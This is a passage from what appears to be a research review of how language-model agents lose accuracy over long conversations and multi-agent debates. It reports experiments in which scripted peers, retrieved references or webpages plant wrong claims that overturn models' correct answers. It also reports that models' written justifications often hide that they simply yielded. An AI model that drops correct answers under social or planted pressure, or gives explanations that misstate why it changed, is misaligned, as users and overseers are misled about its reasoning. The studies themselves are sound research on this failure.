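The point about silence is good, but the claim that better models can't fix the problem is less convincing. By the last turn the context contains every detail, and the bulleted lists show that models can use those details. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also cite a constant degradation of about 60% across models, but in the original results the models kept roughly 60% of their performance. The remedy's success fits either explanation, because the assistant reads the mediator's instruction instead of the old conversation.

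Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, treat the loss as a behavior that training can change. They first taught five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to ask for missing details instead of guessing. Then, for each model, they gave the original the problem as a bulleted list and gave a copy in training the same problem as a sharded conversation, including the copy's own earlier replies. Training pushed the copy's word probabilities in the final answer toward the original's. Afterwards the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn accuracy on math problems, which closed 75% to 100% of the gap. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability. The training changed both what the models wrote early on and how they read it at the end, and these accuracy figures don't show which change mattered more.

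In all these experiments the information arrives late, whereas agents usually get the complete artifact at the start. An agent with clause 14 in its first prompt doesn't need to guess the termination terms, so the 39% drop is not an estimate of how much agents lose when they discuss a contract. The recap result does carry over to agents. Once a conversation contains wrong answers, repeating the full task only partly recovers the lost performance.

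Newer models still show the gap. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the difference between complete and sharded instructions was 13.7 points for OpenAI's Luna, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for a Qwen model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss with and without a search system that fetches documents. The search system added a separate problem because it fetched different documents when the question came in pieces.

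*MIRAGE* (2026) is closer to the case where the artifact comes first. It tests whether agents that handle images and text keep using evidence from earlier in a conversation as the conversation's state changes. Its degradation score was 3.4% for GPT-5, 11.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 43% for each of five open models. GPT-5 sometimes used a tool to look the evidence up again, which may partly explain its low score. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions may be harder, and these scores don't separate that from the effect of the conversation.

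### Problem drift in three-agent debates

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what happens when agents keep debating. Three agents, each with its own expert role, discussed a task for seven rounds and voted on a solution after every round. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B on ten datasets. Becker and colleagues call it problem drift when performance decays over the rounds as agents move away from the original task. They measure it with FOCUS, the change in the solution's score from one round to the next:

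$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ is the solution after round *r*, $y$ is the reference answer and *M* is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a translation scores 0.90, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.80 in four successive rounds. The FOCUS values are −0.06, +0.03 and −0.07, which add up to −0.10, so the debate has drifted. If the fifth round scores 0.91, the sum becomes +0.01 and the debate counts as recovered. The sum equals the last score minus the first because the scores in between cancel. On a multiple-choice question, a change from a right answer to a wrong one gives a FOCUS value of −1.

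The table compares round 7 with round 1. The last column gives the percentage of drifting debates that got back to their earlier level.

| Task | Worse (%) | Better (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 69.5 | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 54.1 | 37.9 | 19.0 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 69.9 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Fill in the blank (WinoGrande) | 8.6 | 6.8 | 39.4 |
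| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 4.7 | 3.8 | 39.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.7 | 8.1 | 23.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 25.9 |
| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 8.2 | 5.7 | 45.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 11.8 | 6.1 | 44.7 |

The share of debates that drifted at any point was 75% to 89% for the three writing tasks, 21% for following instructions and 7% to 16% for the rest. More debates got worse than better on all ten datasets, though the counts on GPQA were close, at 59 and 55. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 60.3% in round 1 to 55.7% in round 7.

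The high rates for writing tasks are hard to interpret, because rewording a good sentence can lower its score. In one translation debate, the agents changed "statement" to "assertion" and "arrogant" to "presumptuous". The sentence's BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, dropped from 56.6 to zero. The new version is a perfectly good translation, and the reference itself contains "presumptuous". (The main results use BERTScore, which is more tolerant of synonyms.)

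Results look much worse in a supplementary test with gpt-5-mini on MMLU-Pro, where 58.9% of 355 debates deteriorated. But no debate stayed correct throughout, compared with about half for the older Llama model. A fault in scoring or answer extraction seems more likely than a real decline that large.

Becker and colleagues also built a detector, DRIFTJudge, which prompts the same model to compare the solutions from two consecutive rounds. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57% of the drifts, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. They meant it to trigger repairs, such as feedback from an agent called DRIFTPolicy, but at that rate most repairs would interrupt debates that were not drifting.

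### Why a growing transcript cannot explain all of the drift

In the voting setup, an agent saw the messages from the current and previous rounds, along with the solution that won the last vote. That is at most five messages of up to 1,024 tokens each, and the limit is the same in round 7 as in round 2. The prompt template in the paper's appendix also places the task and its input before the discussion in every prompt, so the artifact was always present. The dilution formula therefore predicts no further loss of attention share after round 2. Consistent with this, the largest drop on MMLU-Pro, 2.3 points, came at the start of the debate, and every later drop was smaller than one point.

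Even a short transcript can do harm in every round, and the winning solution carries a mistake forward after the messages that produced it are gone. The design of the debates probably contributed too. In 99% of them, the agents first reached agreement within two rounds, but they had to continue for all seven, and every prompt told them to improve the current solution. Agents with nothing left to fix may start changing things that were right.

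One WinoGrande debate shows how this can happen even when every agent has the original sentence in its prompt. In that sentence, Jan dusts the dresser more often than the fan because one of them "was easier to reach", and the agents had to say which. They first voted for the dresser, which is correct. Then one agent argued that the fan is harder to reach. By the end of round 2, all three had chosen the fan and changed "easier" to "harder" in the sentence, which made the wrong answer fit.

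To find the causes more systematically, eight researchers with a background in language processing labeled excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the three messages from the drifting round and the three before it, and could get several labels. The most common were lack of progress (60 excerpts), low-quality feedback (45) and lack of clarity (43). The label closest to losing the artifact, going off topic or failing to follow the instructions, applied to 35 excerpts, or 21%. That share may be too low, since the paper uses the dresser debate as its example of a *logical* error. Only one person labeled each excerpt, so we can't tell how consistent the labels are.

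Becker and colleagues also tried to measure drift by the similarity in meaning between each round's messages and the task description, but this measure had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024). Text similarity is a crude measure, but the result suggests that "problem drift" shouldn't be taken literally. Agents can reach a wrong answer while staying on topic, and they can also wander off topic and still reach the right one.

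### Debate compared with revision alone

Becker and colleagues did not run a single agent that revised its own answer for seven rounds, so it is unclear from their results how much of the drift came from the other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included a control of this kind. It tested teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on hard versions of school math problems (GSM-Hard) and college-level exam questions (MMLU-Hard). In the debates, each agent saw its own previous answer and those of its nine peers, with brief reasoning from each. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same kind of revision prompt but no peer messages. Batra and colleagues use a similar reflection control in their debates of up to twelve rounds. In a third condition, the peer messages were about unrelated problems. Every prompt repeated the problem in full, and a vote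 decided each team's answer.

| Model and test | One agent, one try | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, math | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

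The first row shows why debate should be compared with self-correction over the same number of rounds. Debate raised Qwen's math score 33 points above a single try, but self-correction raised it 35, so the gain over a single try doesn't show that debate itself helps. Without the matched comparison, peer pressure could also be blamed for errors that agents make alone. From one round to the next, Qwen's agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct math answers during debate and 6.2% when they worked alone.

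Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, though for Llama the differences could be chance. The unrelated messages help separate the effect of extra text from the effect of what peers claim. Ministral's math score fell by 17 points with unrelated messages and by 28 in debate, so more than half of the loss appeared even when the messages had nothing to do with the problem. Qwen's score on the exam questions fell by less than 2 points with unrelated messages and by 6 in debate, so the content of the messages caused most of that loss. The separation is imperfect because the unrelated messages contained sound-looking reasoning about similar problems, which may have helped Qwen with its arithmetic.

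Qwen scored 60.7% on the exam questions with either two or nine peers visible, although the two-peer version used less than half the tokens. The harm therefore seems more likely to come from what the peers claim than from the length of the text.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to conformity, because agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure overstates the effect of seeing other agents' answers, since an agent may reach the majority's answer independently. On the math problems, an average of 73.0% of Qwen's agents gave the same answer after self-correction, in which they never saw one another's answers, compared with 83.5% after debate. The 10.5-point difference is a better indication of how much debate increased agreement.

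A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 58.6% on the math problems in debate, 59.0% with unrelated messages and 63.0% with self-correction. Its debating agents abandoned none of their correct answers, but debate seems to have stopped them from finding new answers. At least one member of the team had the right answer on only 59.9% of the problems in debate, compared with 70.0% after self-correction.

Two other checks make the results less dramatic. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer, debate appeared to lower Ministral's score on the exam questions by 26 points, but 82% of its debate answers hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss was only 3 points. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature to make Qwen's answers more varied, debate scored 61.7% on the exam questions and self-correction scored 60.0%, a difference that could easily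 be due to chance.

Current models may change their positions less readily. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three agents debate 50 political and social questions, using models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. In the two-agent debates, agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns, and over 90% of their final choices matched their initial ones, even though they were instructed to be hostile in some turns. But these were opinion questions with no correct answer and no artifact to check, so keeping the same choice could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

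## Experiments that plant a wrong claim in front of a model

When agents debate freely, they tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where the agent reading their messages is also likely to be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the peers' messages themselves. In the usual design, a model answers a question alone, sees an inserted claim, and then answers the same question again. In the contract example, an agent that had correctly reported the one-year condition would read that the buyer may terminate at any time, and then report the terms again.

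Two rates summarize the results. If $t$ is the right answer, $a_0$ the first answer and $a_1$ the second, then

$$\text{harmful revision rate} = P(a_1 \neq t \mid a_0 = t), \qquad \text{beneficial revision rate} = P(a_1 = t \mid a_0 \neq t)$$

Suppose a model first gets 80 of 100 questions right. After reading its peers' answers, it changes 20 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10 of its 20 wrong answers. The harmful rate is 25% and the beneficial rate is 50%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is easier to mislead than to correct.

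### A wrong answer with no speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, used this design to find out how much of the effect requires a peer. They gave multiple-choice questions from seven datasets to six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Before the second answer, they inserted six lines stating the wrong option that the model had rated most likely. In the main condition, each line was just "The answer is X", introduced as text that "appeared before your final answer". They read each answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters, so the answers involved no randomness and the model could not reason first.

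| Inserted before the second answer | Right answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Six lines stating an option that doesn't exist | 15.2 |
| Six lines stating a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same, with each line worded differently | 65.9 |
| The same, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| The same, from named people in casual phrases | 66.8 |
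| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |
| The same, inside a corrupted log | 67.7 |
| The same, inside an unknown webpage | 74.8 |
| The same, inside a retrieved reference | 80.4 |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5% the speaker-free floor. The expert panel added 12.9 points to it, and plain person labels added nothing. The effect survived rewording, so it doesn't depend on exact repetition. The nonexistent option had little effect, so the effect also isn't a response to just any text shaped like an answer.

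Attraction to the planted answer explains only part of the floor. When the six lines stated the *right* answer, models still abandoned it in 25.7% of cases, more often than after the neutral reminders. An odd block of text seems to make these models more likely to change their answers, whatever it contains. Still, on the harmful revisions the planted option gained 0.79 in probability on average, so most of those revisions were to the planted answer.

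A test with open-ended answers gives a smaller estimate of the claim's effect. Two of the models answered without seeing the options, and the planted claim overturned 75.4% of their right answers. But asking them to double-check, without the claim, overturned about 49%, so the claim added 26.5 points. The expert panel added only 2.1 more.

After a harmful revision, the model gave its new answer an average probability of 0.92, so checking for low confidence would rarely catch the error. Asking for an explanation would not help much either, because when Hu and Qu asked models to justify revisions made after the lines with no speaker, 95.0% of the justifications argued from the content of the question, and 1.4% acknowledged reconsidering. Models may still retain the original reading internally, though. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents often still represented their original premise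 after yielding to a majority.

### Social conformity or anchoring

Many researchers call this behavior conformity, after Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people misjudged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a model moves toward a claim because it is in the context, regardless of the evidence for it. Hiding who said what should help if the cause is conformity, but if it is anchoring, the wrong claim does harm for as long as an agent can read it.

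The speaker-free floor favors anchoring, but another of Hu and Qu's tests shows that repetition isn't the reason. The test varied the number of lines and speakers for two of the models. One unattributed line overturned 91.6% of right answers, while six identical lines overturned only 74.7%. The rates were lower when each line came from a different named speaker, at 51.3% for one line, 68.6% for three and 62.7% for six.

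Pure anchoring doesn't explain all the results either. A further test with the same two models kept the six lines the same and changed only a short description of their source. The lines overturned 98.9% of right answers when they were described as coming from "a retrieved reference", and 52.0% when they were described as coming from "an unrelated random string". Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a stated answer as evidence and weight it according to its label. That is plausible, although a model that weighed evidence well would give a random string no weight. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that arguments matter too. With the question and the wrong answer held fixed, models adopted the answer more often when the peer gave a rationale specific to the question than when it gave generic text.

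*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) provides the best evidence that the speaker matters. In its experiments, 12 open models received the same wrong answer from seven peers, and only the group labels changed. Models adopted the answer in 13.3% of trials without labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. (These rates aren't comparable with the 66.5% because they come from different models, tasks and prompts.) Even an arbitrary division into a blue and a green group cut the rate to 4.2% for peers of the other color. A peer's color is unrelated to whether it is right, so this effect is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of evidence.

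Soffer and colleagues then added an eighth peer that gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally sharply reduced conformity. Here the ally had no effect when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, the model adopted the wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of trials. Telling the model to reason step by step halved the rate without group labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups.

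The dispute is therefore partly about which comparison a researcher makes. Small models that answer immediately still show most of the effect when the speaker is removed, but changing the speaker's label can double the rate or cut it by two thirds. Models also differ widely around the average. In Hu and Qu's tests, the expert panel added 1.6 points to the floor for one model and 29.7 for another.

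### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared harmful and beneficial revisions in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six scripted peers named an option without giving reasons. Changing the peers from split to unanimously wrong raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while changing them from the same split to unanimously right raised the beneficial rate only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

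Using the split group as the baseline skews the comparison between harmful and beneficial revisions. In that group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most votes. This lowers the baseline rate of harmful revisions and raises that of beneficial ones. For example, unanimous peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed them almost equally in both directions. Measured from the split group, however, its harmful rate rose by 91 points and its beneficial rate by 43. The other three models did follow wrong peers more readily than right ones, but as Qu and colleagues point out, that may be because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder.

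Real debates lowered accuracy in many groups. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each group's majority vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general exam questions (MMLU) and in four on school math. The largest drop was from 40% to 28% on MMLU, in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. Many of the other changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

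Agents in these debates moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. These are counts, though, and a model that starts with more right answers has more of them to lose, as in the example of the 100 questions. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Social pressure could explain this, but so could question difficulty, since agents disagree more on hard questions. Wynn and colleagues also promised agents a payoff for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce harmful shifts. They did not run a self-correction control like Bertalanič and Fortuna's, so some of the shifts may have come from revision alone.

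### Larger and newer models

Small models might abandon right answers because they know too little. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 71.0% on short factual questions (SimpleQA). With a single wrong peer, they abandoned 11.2% on MMLU. Peers were less persuasive when they sounded confident and slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason.

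Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo kept only the answers that had survived one wrong peer, the rates for four peers fell to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Model size didn't predict how often a model gave in, but models gave in more often on subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between conformity and accuracy across the 57 MMLU subjects. If models give in mostly where they can't check an answer, an agent with the contract in its prompt should do better than these closed-book figures suggest.

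In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. To find out which words each model preferred, they had it fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times. The model then answered a multiple-choice version, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

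With ten participants, that word's share of the answers rose by 49 points if it was another word the model often wrote itself. For words the model had never written, the share rose by 30 points if the meaning was close to the favorite's and by 0 if it was far off. For words the model often wrote itself, the shift ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shifts aren't errors, because these sentences have several acceptable completions, but they suggest that recent models are most open to claims close to the answers they would give on their own. "The buyer may terminate on 90 days' notice" is very close to the actual terms of clause 14.

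### The cost of resistance

Hussain and Nielbo scored each countermeasure on both resistance and receptivity, because an agent that resists wrong peers by never changing its mind is useless as a collaborator. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right. Without any countermeasure, the 23 models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on MMLU. The table shows how each countermeasure changed these scores, in percentage points.

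| Countermeasure | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate (one peer gives a different wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration (change only for a reason you can name) | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five all increased resistance but reduced receptivity. When resistance was plotted against receptivity, these five and the baseline fell close to a straight line on all three datasets, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.90. Six points are few for such a fit, but the same trade-off appeared within almost every model. Qu and colleagues similarly found that asking models to reflect and revise made them less willing to change their answers at all.

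Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. When an agent disagrees with unanimous peers and one side has the right answer, the MMLU figures imply that Reflection helps only if the agent is right in more than $15.3/(7.9+15.3)$, or 66%, of such disagreements. For the other four, the break-even point lies between 53% and 71%. Such a prompt could therefore help a strong agent among weak ones but would hurt a weak agent among strong ones.

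Reasoning was the exception, though neither of its gains on MMLU as a whole was statistically significant. In the 20 subjects where a model can work the answer out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did almost nothing in the subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs evidence that doesn't come from its peers. They expect looking something up to work even better than reasoning, but they did not test this. An artifact in the prompt is also evidence that doesn't come from peers.

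### When the source is in view

Few experiments keep the source visible to the model while peers misreport it, and none described here uses both a long document and a peer that misquotes it. Gong and colleagues came fairly close, but they used short passages. In their experiment, a peer's message overturned 11.1% of the answers that the agent had got right from the evidence.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially hosted models with images as the source. A program drew each scene, such as a stack of blocks or a train of gears, and computed the correct answer from the same coordinates. Each model answered a question about the image, then answered again with the image still in its prompt, along with messages from three peers. The peer messages were either real answers from other models or a single scripted answer and justification repeated for all three.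 The scripted answer was wrong if the model's first answer was correct, and correct otherwise. The table gives revision rates as percentage points above the rates in a control run without peers.

| Model | Harmful, real peers | Harmful, scripted peers | Beneficial, scripted peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.7 | 9.9 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 | 12.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 82.2 |
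| Grok 4.6 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 77.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | −1.6 | 34.0 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 | 38.6 | 72.4 |
| Inkling | 3.8 | 40.0 | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.9 | 52.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8 | 61.3 | 84.4 |

All ten models were easier to correct than to mislead, the opposite of Qu and colleagues' main result. The image probably helps, because a model can check a peer's claim against it. The scripted peers also gave reasons, unlike those in Qu and colleagues' study. Real peers did much less harm than scripted ones, perhaps because they often disagreed with one another or were right.

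In tests of ten models by Jawaid and colleagues, a unanimous wrong claim overturned a third or more of the right answers in six models, even though the models still had the evidence. Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain this, because visual noise lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points in a separate test. When a user disputed answers to the simplest questions in another test, such as how many blocks are in a stack, Grok 4.6 gave up 2.3% of its right answers and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 70.8%. But nine of the ten models had reasoning turned off or set to low, and they may hold up better when they reason at length.

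The evidence is thin when the source is text. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to estimate the probability that each of 48 real fact-checking claims was true. Four peers reported their own probabilities, and the prompt either included the evidence about each claim or left it out. When the model initially favored the correct answer, it gave the truth a lower probability if all four peers were wrong than if all four were right. Including the evidence made this drop 2.5 percentage points smaller, with an interval from −5.0 to +9.9, so it may have offered no protection.

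The same model did better in a simulated network. Without the source text in the prompt, 31.5% of updates moved toward the peers and became less accurate. Putting the text back cut that share to 2.0%. But the remaining errors were larger, and the average gain in accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In both tests the peers reported only numbers, so they could contradict the source but not misquote it.

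A judge with access to the source isn't a guaranteed safeguard either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents accepted a rumor by drawing unsupported connections between true pieces of evidence. Acceptance stayed above 50% after review by a judge that had the original material. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without the peers' messages in view. The messages changed the ratings, so the peers appeared to do more harm according to some judges and less according to others.

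## Measurements inside the model while it reads its peers

An agent that drops a correct answer after reading its peers may have stopped attending to the artifact, lost the information it had taken from it, or kept that information and answered differently anyway. Researchers can test these possibilities by reading and changing the model's internal states, which requires open models. They mostly use small ones.

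### Attention to an image over twenty turns

The most direct measurement of declining attention to an artifact comes from conversations about images. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, studied agents that each receive the original image along with text from earlier agents. In their main analysis, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model that reads images and text, answered questions about whether a given object is in a picture.

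At the first turn, the image received 0.165 of the model's attention on average. Its share fell to 0.099 by the tenth turn and 0.063 by the twentieth, a drop of 62%. The drop was 60% in the middle layers, where earlier research found that models combine visual and textual information, but only 21% in the first layer and 30% in the last. Attention to the instruction tokens, which include earlier agents' descriptions of the image, rose as attention to the image fell.

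The agents' scores also began to fall at about five turns, and by 20 turns they were lower than a single agent's. Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying on one another's text instead of the image, so that when one agent misreads the image, the next agent treats the mistake as evidence.

### How much of the fall is dilution

The context in these conversations grew roughly linearly with the number of turns, so the dilution formula predicts that the image's share of attention would fall even if the model weighted each image token as before. The rest of the context received 5.1 times as much attention as the image at turn 1 and 9.1 times as much at turn 10, so the ratio rose by about 0.45 per turn. If it kept rising at that rate, the image's share at turn 20 would be 0.069, close to the measured 0.063.

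Dilution could therefore account for most of the later decline. But the calculation takes its rate from the first ten turns, so it shows only that the curve has the right shape, not that the messages were long enough to produce it.

Dilution alone could explain the drop in the middle layers, but the small drop in the first and last layers still needs explaining. By turn 20, the rest of the context had about three times its original weight relative to the image. Under dilution alone, any layer that starts with up to a quarter of its attention on the image would then lose 60% to 67% of that share, which fits the middle layers. To lose only 21% or 30%, as the first and last layers did, a layer would have to start with more than three quarters of its attention on the image, which is unlikely when the average is 0.165.

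The measure also adds up attention from every position in the prompt, not only the position where the model answers. Because it compares early turns with late ones, both the amount of text and its claims change. A control with neutral filler text would separate the two.

### The image tokens that matter most

Yu and colleagues grouped image tokens by how the attention they receive changes from layer to layer, then set the internal states of some tokens to zero to find out which ones the model depends on. In one small group, attention peaks in the middle layers and then falls. Zeroing a quarter of this group in the middle layers lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 52.9%. Zeroing a quarter of a random selection lowered it to 78.9%, and zeroing a quarter of the tokens that get little attention lowered it only to 84.3%. In the deep layers, zeroing any whole group lowered accuracy by less than 4 points,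 probably because the model had already moved the relevant image information into other positions. Low attention to the artifact in those layers may therefore do little harm.

Zeroing the whole peaked group in the middle layers reduced accuracy to 25.3%. These are yes-or-no questions, so a model that couldn't see the image would get about half of them right by guessing. The zeroed states must also have disrupted the model in some other way, so the test probably exaggerates how much visual information those tokens hold.

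The peaked group shrank from 1.22% of image tokens at the first turn to 0.10% at the twentieth. This loss is a plausible cause of the later errors, and Yu and colleagues built a remedy, ViF (for "visual flow"), that tests the idea more directly. ViF takes the peaked tokens from one agent, combines them with the instructions and passes them to the next agent along with the image and the usual text. It also shifts some attention in the middle layers away from text and little-used image tokens and toward the rest of the image.

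ViF raised the average score on eight benchmarks across four ways of connecting the agents. The gain was 2.4% to 3.8% for six models of about 7 billion parameters and just over 4% for two models with more than 30 billion. On the object questions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved from 91.0% to 93.3% when every agent could reach every other. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the severity of visual errors, and they gave more weight to errors further along the chain. The resulting score fell by 34% to 40% with ViF.

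ViF requires training that also updates the language model, which could explain part of the improvement. But the gain was marginal with a single turn and appeared mainly in longer conversations, as expected if ViF counters a loss that builds up over turns. Five methods designed to reduce visual errors in single models slightly lowered average scores in the same conversations. These results are decent evidence that the passing of information between agents matters. They don't isolate the effect of attention, because ViF changes the content of the prompt, the distribution of attention and the model's weights all at once.

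### Answers that change before the reasoning starts

Batra and colleagues intervene more selectively, but on text rather than inside the model. Their agents are all copies of one model and debate short questions. Every prompt includes the question, so the agents always have the original artifact in context.

To find out when an agent changes its answer, researchers took responses that ended in a new answer, cut them off before the first word of reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. In Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes made during debate and 22.3% of those made in the reflection control, where agents revise without peer messages. The debate and reflection figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B.

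In many cases, the model was already leaning toward its new answer once it had read its peers' messages, and the reasoning it wrote afterwards supported a choice it had largely made. Better reasoning might still have reversed that choice, but an agent's written explanation is weak evidence about why it abandoned a correct reading of the artifact.

Two further tests on Qwen used other text in place of the agent's own reasoning. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the eventual answer.

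| Text before the forced answer | Debate (%) | Reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Neutral filler | 62.9 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 52.6 | 48.0 |

The filler changed little, so the result doesn't depend on how many tokens separate reading from answering. Batra and colleagues conclude from the last row that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect of debate, because the gap shrinks from 43 points to less than 5. But about two thirds of that decrease comes from the reflection column, which more than doubles. Reasoning about an unrelated question apparently makes agents more likely to change their earlier answer even with no peers to follow.

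### What in a message moves the agent

Batra and colleagues measured the pull of a message with the adoption margin,

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where *X* is the agent's previous answer and *Y* is the answer of a peer that disagrees. In Qwen, complete peer messages raised the margin by 1.95, which multiplies the odds of *Y* against *X* by about seven. The peers' reasoning without the final answer line raised it by 1.31, and the answer line alone by 0.59. Reasoning often gives away its conclusion, so the 1.31 probably includes some of the answer's effect.

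They also swapped the text of a peer's message with the agent's own previous response, so that the agent saw the peer's words under its own label. This moved the margin toward the relabeled text by 0.75 to 1.30 across the three models. Moving the agent's own slot before or after the peers' messages changed the margin by at most 0.03. The name on a message therefore had a much larger effect than its position, which had a negligible effect in these prompts (median length 1,668 tokens).

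### Blocking the route through attention

Attention knockout tests how this influence reaches the answer. The researcher sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero, so that later tokens can't read the blocked text. Batra and colleagues blocked every later token from attending to the peers that disagreed, in every layer that uses attention. They compared the result with replacing those peers' messages with filler of the same length:

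$$\text{influence removed} = \frac{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{filler}}}$$

A value of 100% means that blocking a message has as much effect as replacing it. The value was 132% in Llama and 117% in Gemma, where the block works at every layer. It was 80% in Qwen, where the remaining fifth of the effect probably passes through the running state, which the block can't reach.

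Batra and colleagues treat values above 100% as all of the influence. Dilution may explain the excess, because filler takes up attention that blocked text does not. Blocking an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response instead made the peers more influential, by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so the result isn't a general effect of hiding text from the model.

The block's effect depends heavily on where it applies. When Batra and colleagues blocked only the last position, from which the model produces its answer, the peers' influence fell by just 20% to 30%. Most of that influence had already reached the tokens between the messages and the answer. Measuring only the attention from the answer position to the peers would therefore miss the main route.

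### Attention, decodable information and causal effect

Attention weight, causal effect on the answer, and decodable information can each be present without the other two. Information is decodable if a researcher can recover it from the model's internal states with a separate tool, such as a small classifier.

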